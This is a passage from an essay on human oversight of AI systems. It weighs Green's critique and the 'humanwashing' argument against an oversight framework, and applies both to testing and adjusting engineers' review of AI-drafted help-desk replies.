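Ben Green goes further, arguing against relying on human oversight as a policy after reviewing 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). As Crick summarises the argument, the policies often assume that people can do things that research suggests they can't do reliably, and so give false reassurance about flawed systems. Wilson and colleagues quote Green's warning that such policies create a loophole for agencies to "adopt flawed algorithms and to shirk accountability" for the harm. Before an agency adopts an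 algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

Wilson and colleagues call the misleading use of the label "human in the loop" "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They trace part of the problem to the word "loop". A thermostat has a real control loop, because its output changes the temperature it then measures. Being "kept in the loop" by a colleague only means receiving information, usually without having to act. A supplier who advertises a human in the loop suggests that a person has control, but that person may only receive information. Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the person has and what evidence there is of that effect. If no effect is evident, they write, the claim is probably humanwashing.

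The paper is an argument about language and contains no new measurements. It also overstates one piece of evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when the AI was better than people, the two together did worse than the AI alone. The paper infers from this that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, but a better model could improve the pair's results while widening the gap between the pair and the AI alone. The advice to ask for evidence doesn't depend on this inference.

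### The reply to the critics

*Keeping an Eye on AI* accepts much of the criticism. It warns that badly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm", and that effective oversight may sometimes be impossible. It proposes judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. To achieve this, organisations have to assign the work to trained people, give them time and clear responsibilities, and supply tools that help them notice failures.

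The framework distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can work, and the firm can test each of them:

| What people do | How the firm could test it |
|---|---|
| Handover: take over when the AI system fails or reaches its limits | Switch off drafting for an afternoon and see whether replies still go out correctly |
| Error detection: notice wrong outputs and decide whether to override them | Plant errors and check real overrides with second readings |
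| Synergy: correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, so that the pair does better than either would alone | Compare reviewed replies with unreviewed drafts and with replies that engineers wrote themselves |

A firm may need its engineers only to be able to run the help desk during a failure. Engineers who can do this are useful even if they don't make routine replies more accurate, provided that the firm doesn't also count on them to catch errors.

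Green and the framework reach different conclusions, but both call for evidence that a particular form of oversight works. They differ mainly on what to expect from organisations. Green has good reason to doubt that an agency will look hard for evidence against a system it has already bought. A fair reply in the framework's defence is that removing people would also remove the officials who halted the boarding. Given both points, a sensible rule is that until an organisation has tested its reviewers, it should assess the AI system's risks as if nobody were reviewing the output.

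### Changing or ending the arrangement

Before it runs the tests, the firm should decide what it will do in response to each possible result. A manager who sets the standard after seeing a 70 per cent catch rate can easily conclude that 70 is enough. The person with command over use should make the decision, but somebody who gains nothing from a faster queue should check it.

| Finding | Change |
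|---|---|
| The whole interval for the catch rate lies below the level at which leading is safer | Engineers write that part of the answer themselves |
| Staff do noticeably worse without AI than they used to | Engineers lead on a fixed share of cases |
| Reviewers spoil about as many correct drafts as they fix, errors are cheap and reversible, and no law requires a person | The AI system answers alone, and an engineer audits a random sample |
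| A dangerous error reaches a customer | The firm suspends drafting on that topic until it knows the cause |
| Nobody can check the output in the time available, or nobody can stop the system | The firm does not use AI for that decision |

If the 74 per cent turning point applies to each kind of error, the planted-error results are enough to justify a change. Engineers should write the list of safety steps themselves, because the interval for missing steps, 33 to 67 per cent, is entirely below the turning point. The interval for wrong values starts at about 74 per cent, so engineers can keep reviewing the values.

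Moving to more automation should require stronger evidence than moving to more human control, because fewer people will be there to notice a mistake. Even if second readers find no dangerous errors in 300 drafts, the true rate could be as high as about 1 per cent (3 divided by 300, a standard approximation at 95 per cent confidence). At 120 drafts a day, that could mean more than one dangerous reply a day. The firm might accept this uncertainty for delivery dates, where a dangerous error is hardly possible, but not for pressure settings.

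Test results also go out of date, so the firm should repeat the tests whenever it changes the AI model, the manuals or the number of drafts per engineer, and at least once a year even if nothing seems to have changed. A supplier may update the model without telling the firm, so the contract should require notice of updates.

A firm needs to prepare before it stops using AI. If ten customers a day ask for restart instructions and each answer takes 24 minutes to write without AI, engineers will need four hours a day for work that takes them one hour with it. The firm also needs to know that its engineers can still write the instructions correctly, which it can check beforehand by reviewing the replies they write each month without AI.
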